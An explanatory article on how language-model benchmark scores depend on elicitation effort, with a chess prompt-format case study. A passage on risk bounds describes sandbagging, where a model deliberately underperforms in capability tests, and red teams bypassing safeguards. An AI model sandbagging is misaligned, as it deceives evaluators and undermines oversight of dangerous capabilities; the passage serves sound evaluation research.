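# Measuring how a language model's test performance depends on elicitation effort

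## What a test score depends on besides the model

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing and then, usually, on instructions and solved problems. This training produces a file of numbers called the model's weights. To measure what a model can do, evaluators give it a benchmark, a collection of tasks with checkable answers, and publish the share it gets right. That share depends on both the model and everything the evaluator did to run the test, though readers tend to attribute it to the model alone. The evaluator's choices can change the score considerably. For example, GPT-3.5, the generation of OpenAI models behind the first ChatGPT, attempts illegal chess moves more or less often depending on how the prompt presents the game.

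Elicitation is everything an evaluator does to get a model to show what it can do on a task. Elicitation effort is the tokens, attempts, information, staff time and money the evaluator puts into it.

### From weights to a number

A model's weights produce an answer only when software runs them on a prompt. The evaluator writes the prompt, which contains the instructions, the task and perhaps some solved examples. The software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because the choice is random, two runs from the same prompt can end in different answers. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Claude's developer Anthropic, recommends several trials of each task for this reason.

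Recent models write out reasoning before they answer, and a reasoning setting controls how much. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a UK AI Security Institute study, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran their six main models at a high setting and allowed up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning per call to the model.

A task with several steps usually needs more than one call to the model. A model cannot run a program or open a web page itself; it can only request this in text. A scaffold (some sources say harness) is the software around the model that feeds it inputs, runs its tools, keeps its memory and collects its answers. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the scaffold of the same name, the simplest in wide use, which runs a loop of thought, action and observation. On a question that needs facts from two Wikipedia articles, the model first writes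 a thought about what to look for, then an action such as a search for a named person. The scaffold runs the search and adds the first five sentences of the article to the text. The model reads them and repeats the loop until it writes the action that submits an answer. A thought's only effect is to add to the text from which the model computes its next step.

A long run can contain more text than a model can take in at once, so the scaffold has to drop or condense some of it. The scaffold McFadyen and colleagues used replaced earlier turns with a summary written by the model once the text passed 130,000 tokens. A run ends when the model submits an answer for scoring or uses up its token budget, which is the most text it may read and write in one run. Some tests allow many submissions.

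The score also depends on what counts as success. Anthropic advises grading a flight-booking model by whether the reservation exists in the database, rather than by whether the model says it booked the flight. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submission in a run was correct. When they rescored the same transcripts by only the first or only the last submission, solve rates fell on most of their benchmarks. They made this comparison on runs in which the model got no feedback on whether its submissions were correct.

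All these rules together (prompt, scaffold, tools, budgets, attempts, feedback, scoring) make up the protocol.

### The score as a function

It helps to write the dependence down. Let

S(M, T, P, e)

be the share of tasks T that model M can expect to get right under protocol P with elicitation effort e. A published score is an estimate of S from a limited number of runs, so it carries sampling error as well. P and e overlap but are not the same thing. The protocol sets a cap on tokens, while e records the tokens actually spent, and e also includes work that no test rule mentions, such as two weeks of rewriting the prompt beforehand. A stricter grader changes P and leaves e alone.

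The elicitation gap is then the difference between two values of this function for one model and one set of tasks:

G = S(M, T, P₂, e₂) − S(M, T, P₁, e₁)

An elicitation gap has to be reported with the two levels of effort it compares. "This model has an elicitation gap of twelve points" is incomplete without them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, the average score of the six models in the study by McFadyen and colleagues rose by 11.9 points when the budget increased from 64,000 tokens to 5 million. On HealthBench, which tests answers to medical conversations, increasing the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million raised the score by 0.3 points. The gap therefore depends on the tasks and the two levels of effort as much as on the model. By definition, it can also be negative.

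### What an evaluator can spend

Effort comes in several kinds, which are not fully interchangeable. An evaluator can let the model compute for longer on each task or make more attempts. They can give it information, such as solved examples, hints, a list of the legal moves in a chess position, or feedback that its last answer was wrong. They can also work on the prompt and the scaffold, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further, usually on a small set of examples. Strictly, the fine-tuned weights are a different M, but the usual convention is to let M stand for the weights before fine-tuning and count the extra training as effort. This is reasonable while the extra training is small.

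Davidson, Denain and colleagues introduced the idea of treating these factors as one subject in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They collected published techniques for improving a finished model and estimated how much each one helped. Benchmarks use different scales, so they converted every gain into training computation. A technique's compute-equivalent gain is the ratio C′/C, where C is the computation used to train the model and C′ is the estimated computation needed to train a model that performs as well without the technique. In one case, a model with 6 billion parameters, helped by a second model that rated its candidate solutions, beat a 175-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much computation to train, so the gain was above 26. Most of the techniques they surveyed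 had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20.

The table gives their cost estimates for a technique of each kind.

| Kind of effort | Example | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost per use, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation at test time | The model writes out its steps before answering | none | about 10 |
| Attempts | A second model rates 100 candidate solutions and the best-rated one counts | about 0.05% | about 200 |
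| Information supplied | A few solved examples in the prompt | none | 5 to 50 |
| Further training | Fine-tuning on the use of a calculator, a search engine and other tools | about 0.1% | about 1 |
| Staff work | People mark each step of 800,000 as right or wrong, to train a better rater | about 0.001% | about 1 |

Davidson and colleagues did not count labour as a cost. The computing cost in the last row is trivial, but the marking alone would take over 1,100 hours at five seconds a step.

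Their individual figures are rough, as they acknowledge, so the order of magnitude is more useful than the exact values. They ran no experiments, and the papers they drew on had reason to pick benchmarks on which their technique did well. A huge ratio can also mean only that extra training computation barely improves scores on that benchmark. When they repeated the estimate for written-out reasoning with newer models, they got smaller gains. The following year METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, measured such gains directly on agents built from GPT-4 and already used the phrase "elicitation gap".

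### How effort raises a score, and how it can fail to

More computation gives a model more room to search for an answer and check it. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so it does far more when it writes two pages of working before answering than when it gives only the answer. The intermediate results also stay in the text, where later steps can use them. Tools give the model outside evidence. When Yao and colleagues had Google's PaLM model judge factual claims, it was right 56.3% of the time with written reasoning alone and 60.9% with the ReAct loop and access to Wikipedia. McFadyen and colleagues found that scores on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose by an average of 11.7 points when they raised the token budget from 1 million to 10 million, though they used only twelve problems and the gain varied widely between models.

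Giving a model more room to work does not always raise its score. On a second set of questions, HotpotQA, ReAct scored 27.4%, below both written reasoning (29.4%) and plain prompting (28.7%). Yao and colleagues read a sample of the failures and classed 47% as reasoning errors, including runs in which the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. Another 23% followed searches that returned nothing useful. On HealthBench, McFadyen and colleagues found that some models reached a correct answer and then abandoned it. An agent can also check each step so carefully that its budget runs out before it finishes.

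Repeated attempts raise scores in a different way, by giving random sampling more chances to produce a success. If one attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, written pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.1, ten attempts give about 65%. How much a whole benchmark score rises depends on how p varies across tasks. For example, two models might both score 50% on single attempts. If one always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest, ten attempts leave its score at 50%. If the other solves every task half the time, ten attempts raise its score to 99.9%.

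That arithmetic holds only if something can pick out the correct attempt, which is easy when a program can check a chess move or run a piece of code, but hard for an essay. It also leaves out the tokens that each attempt uses. McFadyen and colleagues held the total number of tokens fixed and compared one long run with ten runs of a tenth the length. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten short runs scored 60.6% and the long run 41.7%. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short runs, presumably because a tenth of the tokens was too few to solve a hard problem.

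A test score also depends on the form of the input. A model performs better when the prompt resembles the training text in which the relevant skill appeared. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who experimented with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, collected early cases. Arithmetic improved greatly when numbers were written with commas, because the commas changed how the software split the digits into tokens. For translation from French, a prompt with ten solved examples did worse than a prompt with none, apparently because GPT-3 treated the examples as a story to continue. Fine-tuning addresses the same mismatch between prompt and training text by changing the model to suit the input.

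It is not always clear which mechanism raised a score. Yao and colleagues credited ReAct's gains to the interplay of reasoning and acting, and described its performance as robust to the choice of prompt. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes both claims. In its tests on household text games, the gains came from close similarity between the solved examples in the prompt and the task, and replacing words in the examples with synonyms disrupted them. This is a serious objection to Yao and colleagues' explanation, at least for prompts that contain examples, but a weaker one to ReAct's loop, because a model needs some such loop to run a command and read the result.

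### Why a score is usually a lower bound

A model that fails a task may lack the skill, but it may also have failed for other reasons. METR's guidelines for elicitation (2024) list failures unrelated to underlying capability, such as a scaffold bug that cuts off half the instructions, a refusal on ethical grounds, or an unchecked answer submitted with most of the budget unspent. The task may also be faulty. Anthropic describes tasks that require a script to be in a particular location but don't specify that location, and advises that when a frontier model fails all of a hundred trials, the most likely explanation is a broken task.

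A success has fewer explanations than a failure. If a model finds a forced mate in a position it has never met, then it can find that mate, even if it later fails to. A model can do a task if it succeeds under at least one protocol and level of effort, so the claim that it cannot do the task is a claim about all of them. In the notation above, let C be the set of protocols and effort levels that matter for the question, such as everything a well-funded team could manage in a month. The model's reach on T is the largest value of S over C. A single test measures S at one point in C, so its result cannot exceed the model's reach. Under-elicitation means measuring at a point where S is far below that reach.

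The set C has to exclude help that nobody would have in the situation the test is meant to represent. Without that limit, Gwern's version of the argument, "The question is not whether a given prompt works, but whether any prompt works," is too strong, because a prompt that contains the answer also works. Failures are still evidence, despite the asymmetry. A model that fails under many different prompts, scaffolds and budgets probably lacks the ability, and each serious attempt that fails strengthens the case without proving it.

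The bound fails when a score overstates what the model can do. Guessing earns about 25% on a four-option test. A score also overstates performance on new tasks of the same sort if the model memorised the solution from its training data or the evaluator tuned the prompt on the test items. If the protocol reveals whether each submission is correct, the score measures the model plus an answer key, so the test falls outside C wherever users have no such key. One success in fifty runs shows that the model can solve a task, but not that it can do so reliably. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's ability only if at least two independent runs had solved it.

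With those exceptions set aside, Davidson and colleagues concluded that developers should test for dangerous capabilities with the best techniques available and treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. They also recommended setting the level that triggers protective measures below the level developers fear, because someone may find a better technique after the model is released.

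## Deciding what the score is for and what help to allow

An evaluator has to decide what the score is for before choosing a protocol. A chess teacher who wonders whether pupils can practise against a chatbot needs to know how well it plays when a pupil types moves into an ordinary chat window. A researcher who wants to know how well the same model can play at its best would give it tools, time and a carefully tuned prompt. Both results are values of S(M, T, P, e), and they can differ widely.

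Official guidance now starts with the purpose of the test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, a network of government institutes in nine countries and the European Union, describes how that purpose shapes every later choice, from selecting the benchmark to reporting the results. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, introduces the agency's draft guide, which also puts objectives first. France's evaluation institute, INESIA, offers a practical way to settle the purpose, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) summarised in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The evaluator names the decision the test will inform, the people the test is for and the results that would change what those people do next.

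### How much effort each purpose calls for

To estimate what an ordinary user gets, the evaluator uses the same product with the usual settings, writes a prompt such a person would write, and allows one attempt. This takes work, because the evaluator has to find out what users do, and a business that builds a model into its own software may have spent weeks on the prompt. NAAIMES suggests mean accuracy as the measure of typical performance. Pass@k would mislead here, because a user who sees only one answer doesn't benefit if a later attempt succeeds.

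To compare models, an evaluator needs identical scoring and some rule that equalizes elicitation effort. The absolute level of effort matters less. A five-point lead under a modest protocol may be a good reason to buy one model over another, but neither score shows how well a determined team could get either model to perform.

To track progress, the evaluator keeps the effort fixed from year to year, so that a rise in the score comes from the models. But any fixed level becomes outdated. A token budget that was ample for last year's models may stop newer ones in the middle of a task, which flattens the curve even though the models have improved. UK AISI found that raising the cap on computation changed how fast the best available models appeared to improve over time, so a progress curve describes progress only at one stated level of effort.

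To bound what a capable, well-funded actor could get from a model, the evaluator has to put at least as much effort into elicitation as that actor would. In its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy on severe risks, OpenAI commits to measuring the full extent of a model's capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the EU's code of practice must use state-of-the-art elicitation that matches both the abilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use. Meeting both conditions may take two tests, because a criminal group and a typical customer put in very different amounts of effort.

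Readers often use a score for a purpose it wasn't made for. A regulator who treats a score meant to reflect ordinary use as the limit of what misuse could achieve gets false reassurance, because the evaluator never tried the methods a skilled attacker would. A company that buys a model because of a score obtained with a custom scaffold and many attempts makes the opposite mistake, and its staff get much worse results than they expected.

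### Forecasting from low and high effort

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) show how large such a mistake can be. They made two forecasts of scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix problems reported in real software projects. One forecast used low-effort results and the other used high-effort results.

For the low-elicitation series, Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models in a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, capping each run at 50 messages and 2 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33%. The best public scaffold known to use the same model scored 62.2%, an elicitation gap of about 29 percentage points. They attributed their lower score to their scaffold's lack of extra test-time computation and of prompts closely tailored to the task.

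Both forecasts take two steps. A straight line links a model's release date t to its rating z on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers and the models earn Elo ratings, as chess players do. An S-shaped curve then links the rating to the benchmark score:

z = ct + d

score = σ(az + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

Pimpale and colleagues fitted a, b, c and d to past results. For the high series, they used scores from public leaderboards as well as from their own scaffold.

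| | Low-elicitation series | High-elicitation series |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, forecast for January 2026 | 54% | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, forecast date of 90% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
| Cybench (security exercises), forecast for January 2026 | 55% | 66% |
| Cybench, forecast date of 90% | June 2027 | December 2026 |

These scores are now out of date, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in 2024 and January 2026 has passed. The forecasts also did not account for models trained to reason at length before answering, and Pimpale and colleagues gave this omission as a reason to expect faster progress. The two series still illustrate well what scores at each level of effort can be used to predict.

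In the low series the scaffold stays the same, so differences between the scores come mostly from the models. The series can predict what a future model would score in that scaffold under those limits, but not what a commercial coding tool would achieve. A government that used the low series to plan for the automation of such work would expect scores to reach 90% almost two years later than if it used the high series.

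The high series can predict the best published result at a given date. But the scaffolds behind it almost always differ from one data point to the next, so it can't separate the effect of better models from that of better engineering. It also isn't an upper limit, because someone may invent a better scaffold or keep a better result private. The level of effort that counts as "high" isn't fixed either. The two forecasts for January 2026 are 33 points apart on SWE-bench Verified and only 11 apart on Cybench. Pimpale and colleagues think this is probably because far less effort had gone into raising Cybench scores. If so, the gap between the series depends partly on how popular a benchmark is. The dates are also uncertain, and the 95% interval around March 2026 runs from October 2025 to September 2027.

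### The same protocol or the best protocol for each model

A fair comparison of models can mean giving every model the same protocol, or giving each model the best protocol anyone has found for it. The choice can reverse the result. Suppose model A scores 60% with the first prompt and 50% with the second, while model B scores 45% and 65%. A leads by 15 points if both models get the first prompt, and B leads by 15 if both get the second. If each model gets the prompt that suits it, B leads by 5.

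With a single protocol the evaluator computes S(A, T, P, e) − S(B, T, P, e) for one choice of P and e. With the best protocol for each, the evaluator computes

max S(A, T, P, e) − max S(B, T, P, e),

where each maximum runs over all the protocols tried with that model.

A single protocol takes little work and is easy to repeat, and readers don't have to trust the evaluator to work equally hard on every model. But no protocol is neutral, and evaluators often develop a prompt on one model and then use it on the rest. Strict uniformity may not be possible either. Pimpale and colleagues called their scaffold uniform, but they showed a worked example of how to use the tools only to models that had no built-in format for calling them. The other models' formats are internal to their developers, so there was no example to show.

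Searching for the best protocol avoids a bad match between prompt and model, but the search has to be fair. If a company spends two weeks on its own model's prompt and an afternoon on a competitor's, the difference in scores will mostly reflect the difference in staff time. The prompts can differ, but every model should get the same hours of tuning, the same number of trial runs and the same stock of techniques, with all tuning done on tasks outside the final test.

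NAAIMES separates producing answers from judging them. Scoring rules and graders should always be the same, but whether prompts and settings should be identical depends on the goal. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise matches standardised settings to relative comparisons and realistic scenarios to threat simulations. So a buyer whose software has one fixed prompt should compare models under that prompt, while someone who asks which model can do more should search for the best prompt and settings for each model separately. An evaluator who has the resources for both comparisons can learn whether the ranking depends on the protocol. In the example above it does, so reporting only A's 15-point lead would be accurate but misleading.

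### Would the real user have this help?

Assistance is information or checking that the test protocol provides and the model would otherwise have to supply itself. The evaluator should allow it if the real user or actor whom the score represents would have it, so the same help can be legitimate in one test and not in another.

Whether a chess test should give the model a list of the legal moves depends on what the score is for. A programmer building a chess application can generate the list with free software, so a test of that application should include it. A pupil typing into a chat window has no list, so a test of that use should leave it out. A researcher who wants to know whether the model can follow the rules and keep track of the board should also leave it out, because the list would do much of that for the model.

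It is legitimate to give a model a compiler in almost any programming evaluation. Programmers have one, so a score without it measures performance under conditions that hardly anyone would choose. It is also legitimate to give the model the tests that already come with a software project, but not the hidden tests that the evaluator uses for grading.

Telling the model during the test whether its submission was correct (oracle feedback) usually isn't legitimate, because few users have an answer key. But an attacker who tries a password learns at once whether it works, and a mathematician can run a formal proof through a proof checker. Even in these cases, the test should copy the real limits, such as a login page that locks after five wrong passwords.

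Task-specific hints are harder to judge. Any chess book advises players to look at checks and captures first, and a user could put that in a prompt without having seen the position. But only someone who had already solved part of the puzzle would know to write "Consider giving up the rook." A workable rule is to allow a hint if the people the test is meant to represent could have written it before seeing the answer. That depends on their expertise. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* notes that malicious actors differ in their skill at elicitation, in the subject knowledge they need to write prompts and assess the output, and in their access to computing. A hint that only a trained chemist would think of is fair in a test meant to represent trained chemists, but it would inflate the score in a test meant to represent novices.

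The purpose of the score also determines how to handle refusals. An evaluator who wants to know what customers can get from a model should leave its safeguards on. An evaluator who wants an upper bound on what an expert attacker could get may switch them off or try to get round them, since the attacker would try too. NAAIMES asks evaluators to record which they did and why.

### Whether a scaffold measures the model or the engineer

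One objection to high-effort scores is that, with a heavy scaffold, they measure the engineer rather than the model. Someone who works out that bug-fixing goes best in stages and writes a prompt for each stage has done some of the planning. Pimpale and colleagues noted that the top scaffolds for SWE-bench Verified often include such work, with different prompts for isolating the bug, writing test cases and retrying.

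People usually use a language model as part of a larger system. A commercial coding assistant, for example, is a model inside a scaffold, so a score for the model alone doesn't describe the assistant. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the network's members agreed that protocols should include realistic scaffolds and reflect real trade-offs between cost and performance. They also agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems, but haven't yet agreed on how.

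Every test also involves some engineering. Even Pimpale and colleagues' simple scaffold included a short, human-written plan that instructed the model to find the faulty file, fix the bug and write a new test that demonstrates it.

Whether a scaffold should count as part of the system depends on whether an engineer has to repeat the work for each task. If an engineer writes the scaffold once and it helps on every new task, users benefit without further engineering, and it is reasonable to count the scaffold as part of the system. If an engineer has to study each task and adjust the prompts, the score reflects a person and a model working together, and the person's hours should be counted in the elicitation effort. Running the scaffold unchanged on tasks its author has never seen shows which case applies.

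### When elicitation bounds risk

A test score is usually a lower bound on what a model can do, but safety decisions require an upper bound on what people will do with it. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, explains when a test can provide that upper bound.

It divides a capability evaluation into four steps. First, the developer specifies a measure of risk, such as the number of backdoors (hidden ways in) that someone inserts into a company's code each month. Second, the developer builds a proxy task that resembles the dangerous work or contains easier parts of it. Third, the developer elicits the best performance on that task, and fourth, extrapolates from the result to the original measure. During elicitation, a red team (testers who play the attacker) stands in for the people who might misuse the model. The team's result is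 an upper bound on what those people could achieve only if the team is at least as capable as they are.

In the earlier notation, let Cₐ be the set of protocols and effort levels open to actor a. The red team's best score is an upper bound on the model's reach over Cₐ if the team has found a protocol at least as good as the best one in Cₐ. No team can try everything in Cₐ, so the developer has to argue from the team's resources compared with the actor's. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber all such terrorists combined, and each is probably more skilled. This argument makes the bound likely but doesn't prove it. It's reasonable if the comparison covers every kind of resource that matters, including specialist knowledge, since a hundred programmers don't match one trained virologist on a question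 about viruses.

The bound can also fail if the model deliberately underperforms in the test. Redwood Research calls this sandbagging and treats it as a separate problem that a red team's skill doesn't solve. Fine-tuning on similar tasks might remove it, provided the model also underperforms on the training tasks and the training penalises this effectively. That is hard to ensure with few tasks. If a developer has ten dangerous tasks and trains on five, a model that sandbags on only one of the ten may do so on a task outside the training set.

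The condition on effort is much harder to meet for openly released models, because anyone can download and modify the weights, and Cₐ grows whenever someone publishes a better scaffold or fine-tuning method. A red team that outmatches lone terrorists at release may not outmatch them two years later, when they can use everything published since. The developer would need a team that could stand in for the whole machine-learning research community, which Redwood Research thinks is probably impossible. The blogger thezvi makes the same point about any widely used model in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, arguing that no team can elicit what internet users will. OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as a lower bound, according to ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

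Redwood Research proposes that developers account for elicitation methods that improve after testing by forecasting how much performance will rise and by repeating the tests as methods improve. When it retests, the red team keeps up with the people it stands in for by reading the same published research. Retesting works as long as the weights stay secure on the developer's servers, because the developer can still restrict or withdraw the model. After an open release, the developer can rerun the tests but can't recall the copies, so it has to allow for later methods before the release.

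## Testing prompts and input formats, with chess as the case

Rewriting the prompt is usually the easiest kind of elicitation effort. An evaluator can write twenty versions in an afternoon and run them all without changing the scaffold or the token budget. It is harder to know which changes are worth trying and whether the highest-scoring prompt is really better than the others. Chess is useful for studying both questions because a program can check whether a move is legal and estimate how good it is, and because the same game can be written in a prompt in several quite different ways.

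### Writing a chess game as text

Chess players record moves in standard algebraic notation (SAN), which names the piece and the square it moves to. Nf3 is a knight move to f3, while a pawn move is written as just the square, as in e4. The first three moves of a game might be written "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3". Portable Game Notation (PGN) puts a header above the list of moves, with the players' names, their ratings and the result. Chess programs often use another format, UCI, which gives the starting and finishing squares, so the same three moves become e2e4 e7e5 g1f3.

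Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN) describes one position and leaves out the moves that led to it. After those three moves the position is

`rnbqkbnr/pppp1ppp/8/4p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R b KQkq - 1 2`

The long first block lists the board row by row, starting from Black's side, with capital letters for White's pieces, small letters for Black's, and digits for runs of empty squares. The rest shows that Black is to move, that both players may still castle on either side, and that no en passant capture is available, and then gives two move counters.

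A move list and a FEN string require slightly different skills. With a move list, the model has to work out where every piece now stands. A FEN string gives the position directly, but the training text presumably contains far more games written as move lists than FEN strings followed by a good move. So it isn't obvious in advance which format will produce better play.

### Illegal-move rate and regret

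The illegal-move rate is the share of a model's answers that break the rules of chess. Some evaluators separately count answers that could never be a chess move, such as commentary or gibberish, because these indicate a problem with the answer's format rather than the model's chess.

Regret measures the quality of the legal moves. A chess engine such as Stockfish, a free program far stronger than any human player, evaluates the position after its own best move m* and again after the model's move m. The regret is the difference:

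r = V(m*) − V(m)

Engines express V in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A queen is worth about 900 centipawns, so a model that gives its queen away has a regret of roughly 900. Engines give a forced checkmate an enormous value, so one missed mate can outweigh hundreds of ordinary mistakes in an average. The median is therefore often more useful than the mean.

Regret can be measured only where the model made a legal move. Suppose prompt A gets a legal move in all of 100 positions, with an average regret of 50, while prompt B gets one only in the 75 easiest positions, with an average regret of 30. B looks better on regret even though it fails in a quarter of the positions. The evaluator can compare the two prompts only on positions where both produced legal moves, but this excludes the positions where the model is most likely to go wrong. It is safer to report both the average regret and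 the share of positions with a legal move.

### A prompt that looks like a game record

In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model, which takes text and continues it. A chat model, like those behind ChatGPT, receives its input as messages and replies as an assistant. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, had the completion model play chess by giving it the top of a PGN file. The header named Garry Kasparov as White, rated 2900, and Magnus Carlsen as Black, rated 2800. The moves so far followed the header, and the model continued the text with its next move. It beat Carlini, a casual player, and made no illegal moves in at least a few thousand. GPT-4, a chat model, couldn't finish a game against him without breaking the rules a few times.

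This setup works because most games posted online are good, so the likely next move is usually a good one. When the likely move is a bad one, the model plays badly. Carlini tried the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White brings the king out on the second move. The model responded by bringing out its own king, a terrible move that human opponents tend to make in such games.

Carlini then tested how much the history of a position matters. He collected several thousand puzzles from the chess site Lichess, along with the games they came from, and used a program to generate legal but absurd sequences of moves that led to the same positions. The model solved only about half as many puzzles with the absurd history in the prompt as with the real one. Carlini gave two possible explanations, which his experiment can't separate. Strange moves may suggest a game between weak players, making weak moves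 more likely to follow, or they may make it harder for the model to keep track of the pieces. Either way, an evaluator who constructs test positions and makes up their histories may get a much lower score than the model would earn on real games.

A single space in the prompt can affect the result. In one game, Carlini's opponent castled kingside, which SAN writes as O-O, and the model continued with "-O", turning the move into queenside castling, O-O-O. It could do this because the prompt had no space after the last move. Carlini added a space only in this case, because the model's tokens normally include the space before a word and a trailing space makes the text look unusual. An evaluator who saw only the score would have counted the result as a chess error.

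### Changing the wording and changing the structure

In early 2024, researchers measured such effects more systematically on gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat version of the model. Its error rates are now of historical interest, but the researchers separated two kinds of prompt change that evaluators often mix. They used roughly 6,000 human games from Lichess, 500 games between copies of Stockfish at different strengths, and 300 games played by GPT-3.5 models. They picked a random point in each game, no earlier than the third turn, and asked the model for the next move.

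One set of prompts presented the game as a single block of SAN and varied the wording around it. The basic instruction described the model as a chess tutor who suggests moves at the level of a player rated 2000. Removing the rating made very little difference, and neither did adding that the model was playing White, which was false for half the positions. Two other changes had large effects that few people would have predicted. Repeating the task in a closing line greatly reduced the number of illegal moves, while adding a line of examples meant to show correctly written moves greatly increased the number of illegal moves. The examples may have done harm partly because one of them, "aRxd3#", isn't valid SAN (the correct form is Raxd3#).

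The second set changed the structure by putting each move in a separate chat message, alternating between the user and the model. One version wrote the moves in English, as in "pawn to e4". These prompts produced more illegal moves and worse legal ones. Across all the prompts that almost always yielded something in the form of a chess move, the illegal-move rate ranged from about 5% to a little over 25%. The completion model, given a PGN header, made illegal moves about 0.1% of the time as White and 0.25% as Black.

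The differences between prompts were much less clear in regret. Regret varied widely from position to position, and the group could compare prompts only on positions where every prompt had produced a legal move. On those positions, the chat model with its best prompts did about as well as the completion model. Someone who looked only at regret would have concluded that the prompt hardly mattered.

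The group then fine-tuned a separate copy of the chat model on each prompt, using the best of several sampled moves as the training target. This removed most of the effect of wording. Five copies trained on single-block prompts had similar error rates and often chose the same move. But the copies trained on move-by-move chat still made clearly more illegal moves, and they agreed with the other fine-tuned copies less often than the untuned model given single-block prompts did. The group concluded that an evaluator who fine-tunes on one format learns little about how well the model could do with another.

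Critics thought this went too far, arguing that more training data, a better learning rate or more passes through the data might have closed the gap. They also asked whether the group had repeated its training runs, since fine-tuning results vary between runs. GPT-3.5 had probably been trained on a huge amount of chess in standard notation, which would make any other format look unusually bad. These are strong objections to a general claim about fine-tuning, and the experiment doesn't show that the gap would remain after a serious effort to remove it. But the group put effort into fine-tuning the move-by-move version and still got worse results than it could have got by pasting the game in as one block. That is enough reason for an evaluator with a limited budget to try several prompt structures before fine-tuning.

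### Why an old completion model beat newer chat models

By late 2024 OpenAI had released several newer chat models, and most of them still played chess worse than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The blogger Dynomight tested models from several developers and found most of them terrible at the game. *Rauno's Shortform* lists several explanations that Dynomight considered. Large models might learn to play chess and then lose the ability when developers train them to follow instructions. Alternatively, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct might have trained on more chess games, or its architecture might differ in some way that matters.

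The first explanation predicts that base models, which have had no instruction training, will beat their chat versions in every model family. In other families, Dynomight found no gap comparable to the one among OpenAI's models. However, the base models got a prompt written as an instruction, which suits a chat model better than one that only continues text. The prompt may therefore have caused their poor results, so the test doesn't rule out the first explanation. Rauno also mentions tests by Adam Karvonen in which many of GPT-4's losses to the old completion model came from illegal moves, so some of the difference may have had little to do with choosing good moves.

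A week later Dynomight had a better explanation, which Willison (2024) summarised in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*. A completion model's prompt is an unfinished game record, so the next thing to write is a move. The chat format puts instructions and message boundaries between the record and the answer. Dynomight found two changes that brought GPT-4o, a chat model, almost up to the level of the old completion model. One was to include three examples of a game so far and a valid next move. The other was to make the model repeat the whole game before adding its move. The new move then directly follows a complete list of moves, much as it would in a PGN file. Repeating the game uses extra tokens, and the number grows with the length of the game.

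*Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* describes much the same trick, a prompt that tells ChatGPT to repeat all the moves so far before giving its own. The trick made a striking difference with GPT-3.5. It also seemed necessary for legal play with GPT-4 at first, but in a test some months later, ChatGPT with GPT-4 could play legally for a long time without it. A prompt that is essential for one version of a product may therefore be of little use in the next.

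A prompt can only bring out skill the model gained in training. Willison cites an OpenAI paper reporting that GPT-4's training data included chess games in PGN, limited to players rated 1800 or higher. He thought this might explain why no other company's models had shown any talent for chess. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash has since played well in a 2026 test, where it made up to ten moves in each of 30 games against Stockfish and had a median regret of 3 centipawns.

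### Letting a program search for the prompt

That result comes from *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026), which mainly studies automatic prompt optimisation. An optimiser is a program that proposes prompts, scores them on training items and builds on the ones that do well, while the model's weights stay fixed. Lesort and colleagues split 1,118 Lichess puzzles equally into training and test sets. Each puzzle requires one to five moves from the solver. The model receives each position separately and gets credit for a puzzle only if it finds every move of the reference solution.

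All eight target models started from the same one-sentence instruction to find the single best move. Each prompt also contained the position in FEN, the side to move and a list of the legal moves. Two of the six optimisers, BootstrapFewShot (BFS) and BootstrapRandomSearch (BRS), only add solved examples to the prompt. COPRO only rewrites the instruction, while GEPA, MIPROv2 and SIMBA can do both. GEPA and SIMBA also use written feedback on mistakes, such as a note that the move was legal but missed the tactic. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which solved 55.4% of the test puzzles itself, wrote the proposed instructions for the optimisers that needed a second model.

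The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved, averaged over three runs. It leaves out cases where an optimiser returned the original prompt in all three runs.

| Model | Original prompt | Best optimiser | Worst optimiser | Any significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3 | 33.9 (SIMBA) | 27.0 | yes |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3 | 9.3 (GEPA) | 7.7 | yes |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5 | 10.4 (GEPA) | 8.2 | yes |
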